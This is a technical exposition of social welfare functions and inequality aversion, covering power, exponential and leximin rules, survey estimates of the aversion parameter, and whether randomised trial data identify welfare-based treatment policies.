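Replacing the common scale with a common zero leads to a different family. Independence of the common zero requires that the ranking of u and v stay the same when the same constant is added to everybody's utility in both. The derivation is the same with ku replaced by u + k, and the solutions are straight lines and exponentials. If Pigou-Dalton also holds, the rule is either the sum of utilities or the sum of −e^(−κu) for a positive number κ. Economists name the exponential rules after Serge-Christophe Kolm. These rules weight a small gain in proportion to e^(−κu), so the relative weight on two people's gains depends on the difference between their utilities, rather than on the ratio as in the power family.

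In the trial example, the best probability of treatment under an exponential rule is 1/2 + (log 2)/(6κ), or 0.62 at κ = 1. This probability is the same whether the utilities are 5 and 2 or 3 and 0, so utilities of zero cause no problems. In Ben-Michael's study of Oregon, it would not matter under an exponential rule whether utility is 10 minus the number of visits or 11 minus the number of visits.

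The drawback is that κ depends on the unit of utility. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, notes that a common-zero condition suits settings with a natural unit, while a common-scale condition suits settings with a natural zero, such as a poverty line. Nebel (2024) holds that the most informative scale welfare could have is one on which ratios between people are meaningful, which is the kind the power family needs.

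A defender of exponential rules can answer the example with decades and centuries by converting κ along with the unit. If κ is 1 per decade, it is 10 per century, and the ranking stays the same, so a change of unit is no argument against the exponential. The common-scale axiom is more controversial than it looks because it also covers real changes in welfare. If everyone's welfare doubled, the axiom would require the same trade-offs as before. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), on decision criteria for triage, rejects this requirement and lets the aversion to inequality vary with the level of welfare. A hospital might then save as many people as it can in a catastrophe and give priority to the worst off in normal times.

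If both the unit and the zero of the utility scale are arbitrary, only one value of λ is possible. The sum of utilities is the only rule that satisfies the first four axioms and gives the same ranking whichever unit and zero are chosen. Blackorby and colleagues credit this result to Maskin (1978).

### Rank weights and leximin

Without independence of unconcerned people, a rule can be averse to inequality and still ignore both the unit and the zero. The weights of 5, 3 and 1 in the example of Ann, Bob and Carl come from the family of Gini rules, which statisticians have also used to learn treatment policies. Number people from the best off (i = 1) to the worst off (i = n), and give person i the weight

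i^δ − (i − 1)^δ

At δ = 1 everyone has weight 1 and the rule is utilitarian. At δ = 2 the weights are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and as δ grows the rule approaches maximin. Gini rules are continuous, anonymous and Paretian, but a person's weight depends on how many people are better off than they are.

Giving up continuity lets in leximin. Its characteristic condition comes from Peter Hammond. Suppose two people disagree about u and v while everyone else is indifferent, and

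vᵢ < uᵢ < uⱼ < vⱼ

Suppose two utility vectors u and v differ only for persons i and j. Person i is worse off than j in both and prefers u, while j prefers v. Under Hammond's equity axiom, u is better, however little i gains and however much j loses. For example, (1.01, 1.02) ≻ (1, 100). *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) shows that anonymity, the Pareto condition and this axiom lead to leximin without assumptions about independence or utility scales.

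Their other route to leximin assumes that we can tell who is better off but cannot compare the sizes of gains. The ranking must then stay the same if we apply the same increasing function to everyone's utility. One such function maps 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 100 to 1, 50, 60 and 61. If a worse-off person wins when she would gain 49 and the other would lose 1, she must also win when she would gain 0.01 and the other would lose almost 99. So either the worse-off person wins every such conflict or the better-off person does. Ruling out the second possibility leaves leximin.

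d'Aspremont and Gevers argue that leximin's need for less information is no reason to choose it, because once we compare people's utilities at all, any saving in information is an illusion. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if gains in utility are also comparable, then without continuity, the remaining axioms and a minimal concern for equality leave only leximin and rules that rank by the sum of utilities whenever the sums differ.

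### A separate scale for each person

Economists call the rule at λ = 0, which multiplies utilities, the Nash collective utility function, after the mathematician John Nash. It is the only rule in the family that ranks lists of utilities the same way whatever unit each person uses to measure utility. For example, multiplying one person's utility by 10 multiplies every list's product by 10, so the order stays the same.

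Conversely, anonymity, the Pareto condition and independence of separate scales imply the Nash rule. For example, (1, 12) and (3, 4) have equal products. Dividing the second person's utility by 4 in both lists gives (1, 3) and (3, 1), which tie by anonymity, so the original lists tie too. If each person instead has her own zero, the same argument with subtraction leads to the sum of utilities. Subtracting 1 from the first person's utility and 4 from the second person's turns (1, 6) and (3, 4) into (0, 2) and (2, 0), which also tie.

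The table shows the best probability of treatment in the trial example under different ways of measuring utility. In the last column, only the ten harmed people's utilities change, from 4 and 1 to 40 and 10.

| Rule | Utilities 4 and 1 | 8 and 2 | 5 and 2 | Harmed people's utilities times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (λ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash (λ = 0) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| λ = −1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1 |
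| Exponential (κ = 1) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Leximin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Nash rule still depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) removes this dependence by adding a reference outcome, called the origin, that is one of the worst possible for everyone. The score is the product of each person's utility gain over the origin, uᵢ − uᵢ(origin). Moving a person's zero changes both terms by the same amount, so the gain stays the same.

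This helps with the earlier example in which a harmed person's success had utility 13 instead of 4 while failure stayed at 1. If the origin was at 0, the same change of scale moves it to −3. Her distances from the origin become 16 and 4 instead of 4 and 1. Both are multiplied by 4, so the Nash ranking does not change. But somebody has to choose the origin. Death may be a natural choice for a heart transplant, but the choice is less obvious for a tutoring programme. It matters because lowering everyone's origin by one unit changes the Nash ranking just as adding one unit to every utility does.

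### Harsanyi's case for λ = 1

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a society that treats risk rationally must add up utilities. His aggregation theorem assumes that both individuals and society rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects if every individual is. It needs no assumption about units or zeros.

A fair coin decides between two lists of utilities for two people, (4, 1) and (1, 4). Each person has an expected utility of 2.5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and getting 2.5 for certain, and society must be indifferent too. Society also evaluates the coin toss by expected utility, as the average of its values for (4, 1) and (1, 4), and these are equal by anonymity. So (4, 1) is as good as (2.5, 2.5), and inequality does not matter. The same reasoning shows that any list is as good as one that gives everyone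 its average.

Anyone who chooses λ < 1 must reject one of the assumptions. Ben-Michael's formula depends only on each person's expected utility, so it respects individuals' indifference, but it violates the assumption of expected utility for society. At λ = 0 it values the coin toss at 0.92 but either result on its own at 0.69. No maximiser of expected utility could prefer a gamble to all of its possible results, though someone who thinks a lottery is a fair way to share risk might. Another option is to deny that expected utility measures how good a prospect is for a person, an assumption that the philosopher John Broome calls the Bernoulli hypothesis.

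### Doubts about independence

The derivation of the power family depends heavily on independence of unconcerned people, which is also open to serious doubt. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that people may care about how circumstances are distributed across the whole population as well as about their own. A patient whose treatment fails may feel worse if it worked for everyone else on the ward. We can answer this objection by including that feeling in her utility, because she is then no longer unconcerned when her neighbours recover. But the power-law value in the trial example leaves out such feelings, since it uses only each patient's own outcome.

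An egalitarian may object to independence for a different reason. Inequality is a relation between people, so the importance of the gap between Ann and Bob could depend on how Carl is doing, even if none of them cares. Moulin replies that we would then have to decide exactly whose utility counts in every small decision. Without independence, a hospital's choice between two policies could depend on the welfare of people in another city whom neither policy affects.

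Blackorby and colleagues strengthen this reply with a much weaker condition, which requires only that today's choices not depend on how well off the dead were if their lives are the same under both options. Suppose also that only lifetime utilities matter, regardless of when people lived. We can then imagine that any unconcerned person lived long ago with the same lifetime utility. The ranking stays the same, but her utility cannot matter because she is already dead in the imagined case. Independence of the dead therefore implies independence of everyone who is unconcerned. An egalitarian can avoid this conclusion by holding that inequality matters only between people who are alive at the same time, but must then accept that the dates of people's lives matter in themselves.

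### Doubts about ranking by utility alone

All six axioms assume welfarism, the view that only people's utilities matter. Welfarism follows from three conditions: the rule must work for any possible utilities, two options must be equally good if each person has the same utility under both, and the comparison of two options must depend only on people's utilities under those two.

The best-known objection to welfarism comes from the economist Amartya Sen, and d'Aspremont discusses it. Suppose a rich person has utility 10 and a poor person has 4, and redistributive taxation would change these to 8 and 7. Now suppose a cheerful motorcyclist has utility 10 and a gloomy pedestrian has 4. The motorcyclist falls into a ditch and is badly bruised, which the pedestrian enjoys so much that their utilities become 8 and 7. Because the utilities are the same in both cases, a welfarist who supports the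 tax must also regard the accident as an improvement. Both changes are improvements under every member of the power family with λ ≤ 1.

The example is a serious problem if utility measures pleasure, as d'Aspremont observes, but much less so if we exclude enjoyment of other people's misfortunes. Blackorby and colleagues favour a broad account of well-being that includes health, liberty and good relationships, which leaves fewer values outside utility. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that rights first exclude some options and society then chooses among the rest. For treatments, this could mean ruling out any policy that treats people without their consent and then using the power-law value to rank the others.

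Giving other values a place inside the ranking is harder. In 1980 Kevin Roberts dropped the condition that options with the same utilities are equally good. He found that utilities still determined a welfare function, and that any option with a higher score on it had to rank higher. Other facts could therefore matter only when the scores were equal. Hammond (2021), in *Roberts' weak welfarism theorem*, corrects the theorem's continuity condition, which was slightly too weak. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argued that the Pareto principle is not the only obstacle to combining utility with other information.

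In the trial example, welfarism gives equal weight to a patient whom the treatment harms and a patient who would have benefited but did not get it, because both end up with utility 1. Many doctors think that causing harm is worse than failing to help, and no value of λ can express this. A doctor could limit the number of people a policy may harm, but the number it would harm is generally unknown.

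## Choosing a value for the parameter

Someone who accepts all the axioms can still choose any value of λ up to 1. In the trial example, the best probability of treatment ranges from about a half to 1, depending on this choice. A decision-maker can look for her own value by answering simple questions about gains and losses, and can compare it with the values researchers have found by asking the public similar questions.

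### Atkinson's scale and the leaky bucket

Most of this research reports Atkinson's inequality aversion, ε = 1 − λ, so the utilitarian rule has ε = 0 and the Nash rule has ε = 1.

The best-known question comes from the economist Arthur Okun. Money goes from the rich to the poor in a bucket that leaks, and we ask how much may leak away before the transfer stops being worthwhile. The same question works for utility. Take a small amount from a person at utility 4, lose a fraction l of it on the way, and give the rest to a person at utility 1. A small gain has weight m^(λ−1), so the transfer breaks even when

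(1 − l) × 1^(λ−1) = 4^(λ−1)

Since 1 to any power is 1, the largest acceptable loss is l = 1 − 4^(λ−1).

| λ | ε | Largest loss, from utility 4 to utility 1 | Largest loss, from utility 2 to utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% | 29% |
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| −1 | 2 | 94% | 75% |
| −2 | 3 | 98% | 88% |

We can also calculate λ from the loss someone would tolerate. If they would accept losing at most 20% of a small transfer from a person with utility 4 to a person with utility 1, then 4^(λ−1) = 0.8, so their λ is about 0.84.

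The same λ can look moderate or extreme depending on how the question is worded. At λ = 0, a 1% loss for one person cancels a 1% gain for another, which sounds reasonable. But it also means that a small transfer from a person at 4 to a person at 1 is acceptable even if three quarters of it is lost, and many people would hesitate at that. The figures in the table hold only for small transfers. If the person at 4 gives up a whole unit, the acceptable loss is 67% at λ = 0 and 91% at λ = −1.

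A second kind of question is therefore useful. Suppose half the population has utility 4 and the other half has utility 1, as in the trial example if nobody gets the treatment. What utility, if everyone had it, would be just as good? An answer of 2.5 implies λ = 1, an answer of 2 implies λ = 0, and an answer of 1.6 implies λ = −1. Someone who answers 2 here but tolerates a leak of only 20% has given inconsistent answers and should reconsider at least one of them.

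### Aversion to unequal income is not aversion to unequal utility

An extra €100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A utilitarian who doesn't care about inequality of utility will therefore support some transfers from rich to poor even when part of the money is lost along the way, and she will appear averse to inequality in a survey about income.

Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of her income y. The utilitarian adds up y^(1/2), which is the power formula for income with ε = 1/2. If we took this estimate to be about utility, we would set λ = 1/2, although her λ is 1. More generally, if utility is y^a for some positive a, the power-law value depends on y^(aλ), so

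ε for income = 1 − aλ

With a = 1/2, an income estimate of ε = 1.5 means λ = −1, not −0.5. For every a, ε = 1 corresponds to λ = 0. Converting any other income estimate into a λ requires knowing how utility depends on income. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, note that the studies they survey measure aversion to inequality in particular components of well-being, such as income or health, rather than in well-being itself.

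### Surveys about income

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, put leaky-bucket questions to groups of students in Australia and Israel. The students' median ε was between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the values economists usually assume. If one person has four times the income of another, an ε in this range allows a loss of only 13% to 24% of the money transferred between them. Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objects that the design did not let the students perceive inequality as the formulas measure it, and that it forced them to behave as if they liked inequality.

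The low figure may be due more to the type of question than to the students. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, mailed two questions to a random sample of 3,000 Finns, of whom 45% replied. The leaky-bucket question proposed a tax on people with more than €3,300 a month to help people with less than €800. In the version for ε = 1, only €25 of every €100 would reach the poorer group. The other question offered a choice between two wage distributions, one more equal and the other with a higher average. Each person received both questions at the same value of ε, which was 0.5, 1, 2 or 3.

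The two questions gave opposite results. Opponents of the transfer outnumbered supporters at every value, which puts the median ε below 0.5, but a majority chose the more equal wages at every value, which puts the median above 3. Support for the transfer fell only from 30% to 24% as the loss rose from 50% to 98.5%, so many respondents were probably reacting to something other than the leak, such as the idea of unconditional payments to people without work. Schokkaert and Tarroux also note that the transfer question starts from an unequal distribution and the wage question from a more equal one, so a preference for the status quo would lower the first estimate of ε and raise the second.

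### Surveys about health

Health economists often find much larger values. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) analysed 244 people's answers to an online survey. The poorest fifth of the population could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. Respondents chose seven times between two government programmes. Programme A added seven years for the richest and three for the poorest. Programme B added three years for the richest and, in the first question, eight for the poorest. The poorest group's gain from Programme B then fell with each question.

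The median estimate was ε = 10.95. At this value the programmes tie when B gives the poorest 3.5 years, because

65^(−9.95) + 81^(−9.95) = 65.5^(−9.95) + 77^(−9.95)

An extra half-year for the poorest thus makes up for a loss of four years for the richest. For small changes, a gain to the poorest counts about seven times as much as an equal gain to the richest, since (74/62)^10.95 ≈ 7.

It would be a mistake to use λ = 1 − 10.95 = −9.95 in the trial example, where utilities are 4 and 1, because a gain at the bottom would count 4^10.95, or about 3.9 million, times as much as a gain at the top. Keeping the weight at seven would require λ of about −0.4. The best probability of treatment would be 0.70 with λ = −0.4 and 0.53 with λ = −9.95. Even within health, the same ε implies different weights on different scales. According to *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free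 and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, ε = 10 gives the most deprived group in England a weight of 4.79 if we measure health by a detailed questionnaire, and 21.69 if we only count years in "good health".

The median also hides wide disagreement. In England, 27% of respondents preferred B even when it gave the poorest fewer years than A. They would make everyone worse off to narrow the gap, which violates the Pareto condition, so no λ describes them. Another 16% favoured gains to the rich, which means λ above 1. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) used nearly the same questions and found a median of 9.1. But only 440 of its 965 respondents could be classified, and 286 of those 440 chose the same programme all seven times (132 chose A and 154 chose B). Only 35 people gave the median answer. Some of those who never switched may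 hold extreme views, while others may just have clicked the same button each time.

Concern for the poor inflates these estimates too, since the less healthy group is also the poorer one. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 studies, found stronger aversion when questions described the groups as socioeconomic than when they used neutral labels. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, separated the two concerns in an experiment with 337 people in the UK. Participants divided a budget among three imaginary people, and each unit produced more health in some than in others. In the first rounds, participants knew only the three people's initials. Their choices give ε = 1.4 for the pooled data and 3.2 for the median participant.

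| Study | What was unequal | Median ε | 1 − ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiel and colleagues, students | Income | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo, transfer question | Income | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo, wage question | Wages | above 3 | below −2 |
| Robson and colleagues (2023), anonymous people | Health | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| Shimamoto and colleagues, rich and poor | Health | 9.1 | −8.1 |
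| Robson and colleagues (2016), rich and poor | Health | 10.95 | −9.95 |

All these estimates assume that people's views follow the power formula, which is doubtful. Schokkaert and Tarroux report a test by Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell with 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel. Fewer than half agreed with the Pigou-Dalton principle in numerical examples, and a third agreed when they read it in words. For instance, many did not think that the incomes 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13 were better than 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. One explanation is that the transfer from the person with 7 to the person with 4 widens the gap between the poorest person and the next. That gap cannot matter under independence of unconcerned people, because the poorest person has the same income either way.

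### Personal risk and inequality in society

In the 1950s, Harsanyi developed the idea of choosing rules without knowing who we will be, which Arrow later used against Rawls. It suggests that if aversion to inequality is only aversion to risk, we can choose the parameter for society by measuring what risks people accept with their own lives.

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 300 people in the UK and analysed data from 297 of them. Participants read descriptions of five lives, from excellent to very hard. In a medical scenario, they chose between a life for certain and a gamble between a better life and a worse one. They then made similar choices as policymakers, between giving everyone the same life and a policy that would benefit some people and harm others. The researchers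 reminded them that the policy would affect them too, in a way they could not foresee. The chance of the worse outcome began at one in two and fell, if necessary, to one in a million.

Excluding gambles that involved death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk, 87% were averse to inequality in society, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk. The median participant treated a loss as 2.2 times as important as an equal gain in their own life, and 4 times as important in society. Neither figure was related to political views. Cooper and colleagues call this loss-to-gain ratio λ, but it is not the power parameter.

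Personal risk aversion would probably understate how much most of these people dislike inequality. The difference between the two ratios is closer to what we need, because the personal gambles already reflect how much each person values a better life. Converting that difference into a power parameter would still require a zero point for utility, which cannot be determined from the gambles. The ratios may also be too high, since people tend to overweight small probabilities. When the researchers corrected for this, the aversion shrank but did not disappear.

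Even a perfect survey would not show that the majority is right. Schokkaert and Tarroux still think that philosophers and economists should take survey results seriously, because the intuitions of highly paid professors may be biased as well.

### Checking a value against large stakes

A λ that seems right for small differences can give absurd results for large ones. Suppose everyone has utility 100, and a new policy would lower half the population to 99 and raise the other half to 101.1. A decision-maker who finds this too unequal must choose a λ below about −8. She must then also reject every policy that lowers half the population to 90, even if the other half gains a million.

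When λ is negative, the contribution of a person with utility m, (m^λ − 1)/λ, can never exceed −1/λ, which limits how much any gain can add. At λ = −9.95, if everyone has 70, no gain for one half of the population can make up for a fall to 65 in the other half. At λ = −1, a loss is impossible to make up for only if the losing half lose at least half their utility. At λ = 0 or above, a large enough gain can always make up for the loss.

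Nebel and Stefansson show in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* that such problems arise for a broad family of theories that give priority to the worse off, and in a more severe form for many egalitarian theories. They find every way of avoiding these problems unpalatable. This is a reason to test a candidate value of λ on large gains and losses as well as small ones.

### Letting the aversion depend on how well off people are

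One response to this difficulty is to let λ vary. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* proposes that a hospital should give more weight to total utility in a crisis and more to the worst off in normal times. It is hard to say when there is a crisis, because the decision itself affects how well off people are.

Suppose one ventilator is available for two patients. It doubles a patient's chance of survival, from 0.1 to 0.2 for the weaker patient and from 0.5 to 1 for the stronger. Suppose also that our rule is to measure welfare by the average chance of survival if welfare is below 0.4, and by the lowest chance otherwise. If we use the average, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and welfare is 0.55, which is above 0.4, so we should have used the lowest chance. If we use the lowest chance, the weaker patient gets it and welfare is 0.2, which is below 0.4, so we should have used the average.

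The paper avoids the contradiction by defining welfare v as the number that is consistent with its own rule. In the simplest version,

v = (1 − v) × average utility + v × lowest utility

A low v puts most of the weight on the average, and a high v puts more on the worst off. Solving the equation gives v = average / (1 + average − lowest).

Now suppose there are many patients of the same two kinds, and enough ventilators for half of them. The table compares prioritizing weaker patients with prioritizing stronger ones.

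| Share of weaker patients | Priority | Average chance of survival | Lowest chance | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Weaker | 0.67 | 0.2 | **0.456** |
| 10% | Stronger | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.441 |
| 30% | Weaker | 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.389 |
| 30% | Stronger | 0.63 | 0.1 | **0.412** |

The recommendation switches when the share of weaker patients passes about 19%. If there are too few ventilators for all the weaker patients, the stronger ones always get priority, because someone will be left with a chance of 0.1 either way.

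A constant λ cannot produce such a switch here. Doubling a patient's chance p adds p^λ (2^λ − 1)/λ to the power-law value, regardless of the number of ventilators. This gain is larger for stronger patients if λ is positive, larger for weaker patients if λ is negative, and the same for everyone if λ = 0.

Under the proposal, somebody must still judge how quickly the weight on the worst off should rise with v, and even whether it should rise or fall is open to dispute. The paper also works out the opposite case, in which priority for the worst off grows as welfare falls, and gives examples from education. One is Indonesia, which directed scholarships to its poorest students after the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

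### Ranking policies without agreeing on one value

A committee that cannot agree on λ may still agree on some comparisons. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, keep continuity, the Pareto condition, the Pigou-Dalton principle and independence of unconcerned people, but allow some pairs of options to go unranked. This gives a set of functions instead of a single one. Each adds up an increasing, concave function of people's utilities, and one option ranks above another only if all the functions agree. They interpret the set as the range of opinions in a society about inequality aversion.

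For the power family, the set can be a range of λ. If everyone's type in the trial example were known, a committee whose members hold values between −1 and 1 could agree on the following:

- Treating everybody is better than treating nobody.
- A 64% chance of treatment is better than any lower chance, because the best probability is 0.64 at λ = −1 and higher at every larger λ.
- Probabilities between 0.64 and 1 remain unranked, since the member with λ = 1 prefers the higher of any two and the member with λ = −1 prefers the lower.

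If all the members had values between 1/2 and 1, they would agree on treating everybody.

One policy is at least as good as another for every increasing concave function, including those outside the power family, exactly when the total utility of the k worst-off people under it is at least as large for every k. Treating everybody gives the 40 worst-off people a total of 40, while a coin flip gives them 55. But treating everybody gives all 100 people a total of 280, while a coin flip gives them 265, so neither policy is at least as good as the other for every such function.

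The best policy sometimes doesn't depend on ε. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* compares ways of preventing falls among older people. If the public sector pays up to £20,000 for a year of healthy life, the same combination of services is best at every level of inequality aversion ε that the study tried. At £30,000, that combination is still best at ε = 0 and ε = 5, but a different one is best at ε = 11, so the choice of ε affects the decision only at the higher amount.

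### Tuning λ until a favoured policy wins

In the trial example with known types, every treatment probability above one half is optimal for some λ. An official who has already decided to treat 70% of people can solve the earlier equation for λ, get −0.42, and say that the policy maximises collective utility. This would be true, but it would not justify treating 70%, because the official chose λ = −0.42 only to produce that result.

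Survey estimates of ε differ enough that anyone who knows the threshold at which the preferred policy changes can pick the study that gives the answer they want. Robson, Asaria and colleagues apply their estimate of 10.95 to two ways of spending a fixed budget on reminders about bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone gains 4,000 healthy years per 100,000 people, while targeting the poorest gains 3,850. The targeted programme is better when ε is above 8, so it is better at 10.95 but not at the 3.2 from the experiment on anonymous people.

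Judgements about particular cases can still be good evidence about λ, as long as they are not about the case in dispute. A hospital could use simple questions like the leaky bucket to choose λ before anyone calculates which policy ranks first, and then use the same value for its next decision. It could also publish the value at which the top-ranked policy changes, so people who disagree about λ can see whether their disagreement affects the choice.

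## Checking whether trial data determine the value

A hospital that has chosen λ still has to work out which policy has the highest value. So far we have assumed that we know how many people the treatment helps and how many it harms, but a trial shows only the success rate in each arm. These two rates are enough to calculate the power-law value of some policies, but not of most lotteries, however many patients take part.

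### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose the trial in our example is so large that chance error is negligible, and we know that 50% of people succeed without the treatment and 60% with it. Let h be the share of people whom the treatment harms. As before, each success rate is the sum of two types' shares. The share who always succeed is therefore 0.5 − h, the share helped is 0.6 − (0.5 − h) = 0.1 + h, and the remaining 0.4 − h never succeed.

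No share can be negative, so h must lie between 0 and 0.4. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that the data cannot exclude any value in this range. A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions fix it at a single number, and partially identified if they only confine it to a range. Here the average effect of the treatment is point-identified, but h is partially identified.

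Recall that at λ = −1 expected utilities of 4, 2.5 and 1 contribute 0.75, 0.6 and 0 to the value. If everybody gets the treatment, 60% of people have utility 4, so the value is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 whatever h is. If a random half get it, the helped and harmed people, who together make up 0.1 + 2h of the population, all have 2.5. The value is then

(0.5 − h) × 0.75 + (0.1 + 2h) × 0.6 = 0.435 + 0.45h

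Every row of this table would produce the same trial results.

| h | Always succeed, per 100 | Never succeed | Helped | Harmed | Value of a coin flip (λ = −1) | Best π (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.435 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 49 | 39 | 11 | 1 | 0.440 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.480 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0.525 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 0.615 | 0.55 |

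Treating everybody is better than the coin flip if h is below 1/30 and worse if h is above 1/30. Treating everybody is as good as giving each person a utility of 1.82, while the coin flip is as good as giving each person between 1.77 and 2.60, depending on h. A hospital that has settled on λ = −1 therefore cannot tell from the trial which policy to choose.

At λ = 1 the problem disappears. The contributions are 3, 1.5 and 0, so the coin flip is worth

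(0.5 − h) × 3 + (0.1 + 2h) × 1.5 = 1.65

and the terms in h cancel.

### A test for any objective

The cancellation follows from the general rule that an experiment shows how common each potential outcome is but not the joint distribution, which is how often each pair of potential outcomes occurs in the same person. Kallus gives the example of a website that tries out a new design and finds that half of its users click under the old design and half under the new one. The design may affect nobody, with half of the users always clicking and half never clicking. Or it may affect everybody, with half clicking only under the new design and half only under the old one. The experiment would give the same results in both cases.

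Suppose our objective is the average over people of some function g(Y(0), Y(1)). If a trial is to determine it, the average must be the same in these two populations, so

g(success, success) + g(failure, failure) = g(failure, success) + g(success, failure)

The left side is for a pair in which one person always succeeds and the other never does, and the right side is for a pair in which treatment helps one person and harms the other.

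If this condition holds, g is the sum of a part that depends only on Y(0) and a part that depends only on Y(1). The first part can be g(Y(0), failure) and the second g(failure, Y(1)) − g(failure, failure). These always add up to g for three of the four types, and the condition ensures that they also do for people who always succeed. The untreated arm then gives the average of the first part, and the treated arm gives the average of the second. If the condition fails, the objective changes with h at a rate equal to the right side of the condition minus the left.

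For the power-law value with a coin flip at λ = −1, the left side is 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. They differ by 0.45, the coefficient of h above. At λ = 1, both sides are 3.

The same thing happens for any treatment probability π strictly between 0 and 1. A helped person has utility 1 + 3π and a harmed person has 4 − 3π. These add up to 5, as do 4 and 1, but both lie strictly between 1 and 4. Replacing a person at 4 and a person at 1 with these two is therefore like a Pigou-Dalton transfer, which raises the total if λ is below 1, lowers it if λ is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if λ = 1.

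With more than two outcome levels, the condition must hold for every pair of untreated outcomes combined with every pair of treated outcomes. Let a be a person's utility without treatment and b her utility with it, so m = (1 − π)a + πb. The function splits only if the effect of raising b does not depend on a, which means that its derivative with respect to both must be zero. For the power-law contribution this derivative is

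π(1 − π)(λ − 1) m^(λ−2)

It is zero only if π is 0, π is 1 or λ is 1. Otherwise it has the same sign everywhere, so the two sides are never equal.

The trial also leaves more of the type shares undetermined when there are more outcome levels. With success and failure there are four types, and the trial supplies three equations, counting the requirement that the shares add up to 1. In Ben-Michael's study of Oregon, people have between 0 and 10 emergency visits, which makes 121 types and only 21 equations. Finding the range of possible values then requires a computer.

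### When the two arms are enough

Ben-Michael writes that the power-law value "is not point-identifiable" when λ differs from 1, which is true of lotteries but not of deterministic policies. Under a deterministic policy, m is the utility of one potential outcome, so we need only one arm for each type of patient. For the rule "treat everybody over 65", we take the over-65s from the treated arm and everyone else from the untreated arm, and average their contributions. A hospital that won't use lotteries can therefore rank all its options at any λ from the trial alone.

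For λ above 1, the trial is enough even if the hospital allows lotteries. The value is then convex in π, so at least one of the best policies is deterministic, and the trial can find it. At λ = 2, for example, treating everybody is worth 4.5, treating nobody is worth 3.75 and the coin flip is worth 4.01 − 2.25h. This argument fails if a shortage or a rule limits the hospital's choice, for instance if it has enough of the drug for only half of its patients and no way to distinguish them. It also matters little to anyone who accepts the Pigou-Dalton principle, which excludes these values of λ.

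Slightly below λ = 1, the trial can determine the best policy without determining the value of every policy. Treating everybody is best in the example if lowering π slightly from 1 would do more harm to the helped people than good to the harmed people. This requires

4^(1−λ) ≤ (0.1 + h)/h

The right side falls as h rises, reaching 1.25 at the highest possible h, 0.4. The inequality therefore holds for every possible h if λ is at least about 0.84. A hospital with λ = 0.9 can treat everybody without knowing how many people the treatment harms.

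A trial does not determine regret, even at λ = 1. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the oracle policy, which gives each person the better of her two potential outcomes. Under the oracle policy, the only people who fail are those who would fail with or without treatment, so its value at λ = 1 is 3 × (0.6 + h) = 1.8 + 3h. The regret is 3h for treating everybody, 0.15 + 3h for the coin flip and 0.3 + 3h for treating nobody. We do not know h, but all three regrets include the same 3h, so we can still rank the policies. At λ = −1 the regret is 0.75h for treating everybody and 0.015 + 0.3h for the coin flip, and the ranking again depends on whether h is above 1/30.

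### Koch and Imai's theorem

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a general version of the splitting rule for any finite number of treatments and outcome levels. Their loss ℓ(d; y) measures how bad it is to choose treatment d for a person with potential outcomes y = (y₀, y₁, ...). It may depend on outcomes that did not happen, such as whether a patient who died would have survived without the treatment. The risk of a policy is its average loss.

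The theorem holds when the data come from a randomised trial, or from any other study in which the treatment a person received is unrelated to her potential outcomes once we take her recorded characteristics into account. The data then determine the difference in risk between every pair of policies exactly when the loss has the form

ℓ(d; y) = c(y) + w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + ...

with one w for each treatment. Koch and Imai call such a loss additive. The term c(y) can combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it must not depend on the treatment chosen, so it cancels when we compare two policies. Regret at λ = 1 is an example, with the oracle's utility as c(y). If the loss can do without c(y), the data determine the risk itself and not only the differences.

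An additive loss is sufficient because each term w depends on only one potential outcome, so one arm of the trial gives its average. To show that an additive loss is also necessary, Koch and Imai compare a policy that gives everyone treatment d with one that gives everyone a different treatment. To get the difference in risk, they multiply the difference in loss for each possible combination of potential outcomes by that combination's share of the population, then add up the products.

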